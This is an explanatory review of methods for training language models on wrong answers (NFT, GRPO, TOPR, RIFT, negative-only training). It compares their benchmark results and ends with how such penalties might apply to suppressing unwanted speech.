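### From whole answers to tokens

The ratio for a long answer can vary widely, so Chen and colleagues apply the formula to each token. The logarithm is undefined if rR reaches 1. At a success rate of 0.25, this happens when a token becomes four times as likely. NFT prevents this by setting a minimum value for the wrong-answer ratio while still letting the gradient through.

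NFT sets the floor at 1, so the 0.93 in the example would count as 1, and a wrong token gets no extra penalty for having become more likely. With a floor near zero, such tokens got very large penalties and accuracy fell. Giving more weight to questions with a low success rate raised accuracy. NFT drops any question on which all attempts succeed or all fail.

Applying the method to individual tokens makes it approximate. The mixture equation holds at a given token only if r is the model's chance of success from that point on, which drops after a mistake. NFT uses the same r for every token in an answer, so it doesn't separate the faulty step in a wrong answer from the sound ones around it.

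### GRPO and the claimed equivalence

The usual way to train on right and wrong answers together is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*. PPO needs a second network to estimate the model's expected score. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of a group of answers to the same question. It subtracts this average from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

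If 4 of 16 answers are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer in proportion to that weight. Like PPO, GRPO stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved past a set margin.

On the same 16 answers, NFT's first update gives right answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones 0.33. If the question is also weighted by √((1 − r)/r), which is 1.73 here, these weights become 1.73 and 0.58, the same as in GRPO.

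Chen and colleagues prove that the two gradients are equal when the rewards are 0 or 1, the question weight is the one just given, and the floor is no higher than 1. Training must also be strictly on-policy, with a single update on each fresh batch, so that R is still 1 for every token. The proof uses GRPO without a KL penalty. With a question weight of 1 − r, NFT matches Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

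GRPO and NFT start to differ when training makes several updates on one batch. GRPO cuts off the update for a token whose probability has changed too much, whereas NFT changes the update's strength gradually.

Chen and colleagues take the equivalence as a sign that supervised learning can do what people had credited to reinforcement learning. One can equally read it as showing that NFT under these conditions is GRPO, derived differently. NFT then also shares GRPO's tendency to penalise useful words in nearly correct answers, which Deng and colleagues measured in GRPO.

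### What the wrong answers added

Chen and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, on about 17,000 mathematics questions with whole-number answers. All methods used the same data and general settings, and they ran each method three or four times on the 7B model. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO.

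| Training | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| Right answers only | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| DPO, repeated on new samples | 48.9 | – |
| GRPO | 49.5 | – |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

NFT beat training on right answers alone by 3.4 points for the 7B model and 6.4 points for the 32B model. Right answers accounted for about four fifths of NFT's total gain at both sizes. Chen and colleagues suggest that negative feedback matters more in larger models, but their 32B model, unlike the 7B model, had no special training in mathematics, so size may not be the reason.

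The lead over GRPO is less convincing. About 70% of it comes from AMC 2023, a competition set of only 40 problems, where NFT scored 88.5 and GRPO 79.5. On the other five benchmarks the average gap is 0.8 points, and GRPO was ahead on OlympiadBench, by 51.8 to 47.3. There was no GRPO run at 32B. NFT's 2.8-point lead over DPO, the pairwise method, is a little larger than its lead over GRPO, and NFT doesn't need to arrange the answers in pairs.

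Training on right answers alone made the models' next-token predictions steadily more certain, whereas NFT and DAPO made them less certain. The lower certainty probably helps a model find solutions it wouldn't otherwise try.

### Labelling failed attempts

Despite its similar name, negative-aware training works differently. Renxi Wang and colleagues developed it in *Learning from Failure* (2024) for agents, which are language models that carry out a task through a series of actions such as searches or calculations. According to *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026), the method marks a failed attempt with a prefix. This makes it a form of reward conditioning, with no direct penalty on failures.

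*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* also cites a 2025 finding by Hamdan and Yuret that models learn much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. The paper therefore trains a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning. This is in tension with Deng and colleagues' results on nearly correct answers. A near miss gives the most information about where the reasoning went wrong, but a single penalty on the whole answer doesn't single out the tokens where the error occurred.

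*Learning from Mistakes* reports that training on negative reasoning samples improves performance outside the training domain, which suggests that some failed reasoning is worth imitating. Much of a failed solution may be sound, and a model can learn from those parts without any label.

### Tapering the penalty

Generating new samples takes a lot of compute, so developers often want to reuse one set of answers for many updates. Constant penalties on the same wrong answers then ruin the model's performance. Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR; Le Roux and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by treating right and wrong answers differently.

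REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, multiplies the gradient of an answer's log-probability by its reward, here +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. TOPR leaves the update on right answers unchanged, so training on them is ordinary SFT. It multiplies the update on a wrong answer by the answer's current probability divided by its probability when sampled, capped at 1.

The penalty disappears quickly. If every token in a 200-token wrong answer becomes 2% less likely, the answer's ratio and weight both fall to about 0.02. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective is bounded. Any fixed minimum weight on wrong answers, however small, would make it unbounded again. Right answers aren't weighted this way because a correct solution that the model rarely finds would have a tiny weight, and the model would hardly learn it.

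The cap matters when most of the answers are wrong. Le Roux and colleagues trained a model without it on data with 60% wrong answers, after loosening the usual limit on gradient size. By the end of training, 31% of the model's solutions were in an invalid format, compared with 12% for the starting model. TOPR, which keeps the cap, still improved on the starting model in that test. Under the default settings, the two versions performed equally well.

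In the main experiment, Llama 3 8B trained for one pass on 16 attempts at each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems. After training with plain REINFORCE, the model produced mostly degenerate text. PPO soon stopped improving because most answers moved outside the range in which it updates them. DPO did better than PPO, but both DPO and training on right answers only ended well below TOPR. Most of TOPR's advantage over training on right answers only came from problems that the model had rarely or never solved. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, TOPR almost doubled the starting model's single-attempt accuracy.

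Le Roux and colleagues then used TOPR to train a verifier, a model that judges whether a solution is correct. Its accuracy rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, partly because the share of unreadable verdicts fell from 34.2% to 0.9%. Weighting a vote among 32 solutions by its verdicts gave 61.5% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for an unweighted vote.

TOPR worked best when right answers carried only 10 to 20% of the total weight, regardless of their share of the data. Over several rounds of training on the school problems, a version that kept one right answer per problem and filled the rest of the batch with wrong ones reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. KTO's recommended weights instead favour good answers. TOPR may work with more weight on wrong answers because each penalty fades so quickly.

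### A penalty on the probability itself

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) makes a simpler change that needs no record of the old probabilities. It keeps the usual log p for right answers but replaces it with p for wrong ones. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the loss on wrong answers stays bounded.

They justify this by showing that the gradient of log p with respect to p goes to infinity as p approaches zero. On the logits, though, the only problem with log p is that its push doesn't fade. Minimising p pushes a bad token's logit down by p(1 − p). The two objectives compare as follows.

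| Probability of the bad token | Unlikelihood | Minimising log p | Minimising p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Minimising p has little effect on tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1. It barely changes the probability of a comma that the model predicts with near certainty, whereas unlikelihood training would penalise that comma most heavily. This is a drawback when the goal is suppression, because minimising p would also do little to reduce the probability of a slur that the model is almost certain to write.

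The published formula uses the probability of the whole answer. Like an unlikelihood penalty on a whole answer, it would have almost no effect on a long answer unless the code applies it token by token.

Liu and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 3,000 MATH problems and gave right answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −0.2. These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-1.7B |
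|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.5 | 29.0 | 29.5 |
| Right answers only | 25.6 | 45.8 | 42.4 |
| DPO | 31.0 | 40.7 | 41.6 |
| RIFT | 37.0 | 48.7 | 44.3 |

When the training problems came from another collection, NuminaMath, RIFT beat training on right answers alone by 1.8, 3.4 and 3.9 points. The 11-point lead in the table's first column therefore looks unusually large.

The comparisons aren't quite fair to the other methods. Training on right answers used a learning rate five times as high as RIFT's and a different software library, so RIFT's gentler training may account for some of the gain. The DPO pairs were also odd, because each one paired a sampled answer with the textbook solution and preferred the sampled answer whenever it was correct. About two thirds of the 1.5B model's samples on MATH were correct, so most of its pairs trained it to move away from a correct solution.

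### Wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues trained only on the wrong answers. In each round, the model made eight attempts at each problem in a batch from MATH, and training penalised the failures. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 1 attempt and with 256, where a problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 |
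|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Training with penalties alone came within a point of PPO and GRPO on single attempts at MATH. With 256 attempts, it matched the starting model's coverage. Training on right answers alone raised the share of problems that the model never solved in 256 attempts from 3.1% to 8.8%. The AIME figures at 256 attempts are much weaker evidence, because the competition has only 30 problems and each one changes the score by 3.3 points.

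Zhu and colleagues explain the result with the p(1 − p) gradient from the table above. The penalty barely changes tokens whose probability is already close to 1. When it lowers a token's probability, it redistributes the lost probability among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities. The method therefore refines the model's existing knowledge without adding to it.

A test on Qwen3-4B fits this account. The model has a mode for reasoning at length before it answers, but the team trained and tested it with that mode off. Penalising wrong answers raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with the mode on. Training on right answers did not improve the score.

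Zhu and colleagues also tried keeping the right answers at a tenth of their normal weight. This matched PPO's 76.6% on single attempts at MATH and kept coverage nearly intact at 96.7%. Like TOPR, this method uses a large share of negative signal.

### When the model doesn't know the subject

If penalties only move probability to answers that the model already considers plausible, they should fail where most of those answers are wrong. Suppose training removes a wrong answer with a probability of 0.3 and spreads that probability over the remaining answers in proportion to their own probabilities. This would raise a success rate of 60% to 86%, but a success rate of 1.5% to only 2.1%. The squeezing effect can make matters worse, because the most likely remaining answer gains the most and is probably wrong too.

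In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained each model with DAPO, then repeated the training with only the wrong answers or only the right ones. SynLogic is a collection of artificial logic puzzles that both models could hardly solve.

| Model and test | Start | Both | Wrong only | Right only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 70.3% |
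| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5% | 42.6% | 1.5% | 24.8% |
| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8% | 21.0% | 0.0% | 13.0% |

Training on wrong answers alone recovered over 90% of DAPO's gain for Qwen in mathematics but none of it on the logic puzzles. Wu and colleagues conclude that the method works only when the model is already strong in the domain, which they measure by its success over several attempts.

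Llama's mathematics results fit this rule less well. Wu and colleagues class Llama as weak at mathematics, yet training on wrong answers alone gave 4.4 points of DAPO's 6.1-point gain, slightly more than training on right answers alone. The rule may depend more on whether the model can solve some of the problems than on whether it is good at them.

On the SynLogic puzzles, penalizing wrong answers did not help by itself, but adding it to training on right answers raised Qwen's score from 24.8% to 42.6%. Presumably, training on right answers shifts the probability removed from wrong answers toward good ones.

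Qwen may have seen some of the mathematics tests before. Given the first 60% of a MATH500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 21% of cases. Wu and colleagues therefore looked at Operation, a category of the reasoning test KOR-Bench, where they found no signs of memorisation but both models had some ability. Llama's score rose from 60.4% to 67.2% after training on wrong answers alone, and to 76.0% with DAPO. Memorised test problems can't explain the gain from wrong answers, though it is less than half of DAPO's.

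### Following negative updates through a training run

Most methods mix penalties with positive updates, which may change what the penalties do. Wang and colleagues (December 2025, revised 2026) separated the two with endpoint probing, a technique that works backwards from the finished model.

1. The finished model answers a set of prompts that were not in the training data. These answers are the endpoints.
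2. At each saved stage of training, a program computes how the parameters would have to move to make the endpoints more likely.
3. It computes separately how the positive and the negative part of the training loss would move the parameters.
4. It multiplies each of these movements by the one from step 2, parameter by parameter, and adds up the products. A positive total means that this part of the loss pushes the model towards its final answers.

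For example, a model might have two parameters and endpoints that imply a movement of (2, 1). If the positive updates move the parameters by (3, 1) and the negative updates move them by (−1, −2), their scores are 7 and −4. The total is 3, so training still moves toward the final answers, but the negative updates slow it down. Wang and colleagues compared the scores with the actual effects of single updates in DPO and PPO and found an almost perfect correlation.

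| Method | Positive updates | Negative updates |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | None | Towards the endpoints throughout |
| DPO, prompts like the training ones | Towards the endpoints | No clear direction |
| DPO, prompts from another dataset | Towards them early, away later | Away early, towards them later |
| PPO and GRPO | Towards the endpoints | Away from the endpoints |

In the NPO experiments, two small Llama models were trained to forget some of the fictional authors in TOFU. The penalties didn't specify a replacement answer, but they kept pushing the models towards the same final answers. This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found when training on wrong answers alone.

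In DPO, penalties played this role only late in training and only on out-of-distribution prompts, which come from a source other than the training data. Early in training, the penalties usefully restrained the positive updates. Removing the negative updates at that stage lowered the model's win rate, as did removing the positive updates late in training. Wang and colleagues then gradually shifted DPO's emphasis from the preferred answers to the rejected ones, and this version outscored standard DPO on each model they tested.

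In PPO and GRPO, the two kinds of update roughly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues concede that they can't tell from the scores whether the remaining alternatives are any better. They didn't examine NFT, but its penalties should behave the same way when training is strictly on-policy, because its gradient is then the same as GRPO's.

A stable target can still be a bad one, because the endpoints are whatever the finished model writes. A run that ended in fluent nonsense could score as well as one that ended in sensible replies.

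### From wrong answers to unwanted speech

The experiments with NFT, TOPR, RIFT and training on wrong answers alone all used mathematics or logic, and none counted insults, leaked secrets or dangerous instructions. The losses should work the same way on other subjects, since a penalty that fades as an output becomes rarer doesn't depend on what the output is about. A chat model that is polite 99% of the time is also more like Qwen on mathematics than Qwen on logic puzzles, because when training makes an insult less likely, most of the alternatives are acceptable.

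Rare faults are a problem, though, because NFT and GRPO learn nothing from a group in which every answer is good. If a model writes an insult in 1% of its replies, about 92% of ordinary prompts will produce a group of eight replies with no insults. At one insult in 10,000 replies, 80,000 samples would contain only about eight insults. Training would need prompts that provoke the model, and the penalties would cover only the kinds of provocation somebody had thought to include.

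The measures of success also differ. Zhu and colleagues value variety because one right answer in 256 attempts is enough to solve a problem, but when the goal is to prevent unwanted speech, a single bad reply in 256 is a failure. A method that keeps a model's answers varied may also keep its rare bad ones, and measuring accuracy on mathematics wouldn't reveal them.

Speech also lacks a checker as reliable as the known answer to a math problem. TOPR and NFT can penalize wrong answers heavily because the labels are almost always correct. With a toxicity classifier, the same training would also penalize harmless replies that the classifier had misjudged.

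Penalised text can even leak into a model's outputs. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) showed Pythia-160M, a very small model, certain passwords only in examples that trained it not to output them. It still guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance. Roger designed the training set-up to produce this effect, so the result doesn't show how common such leaks are. The risk is greatest when developers add bad text that the model didn't write, such as a real password or a security flaw. A model's own wrong answers carry less of this risk, because the model could already write them.
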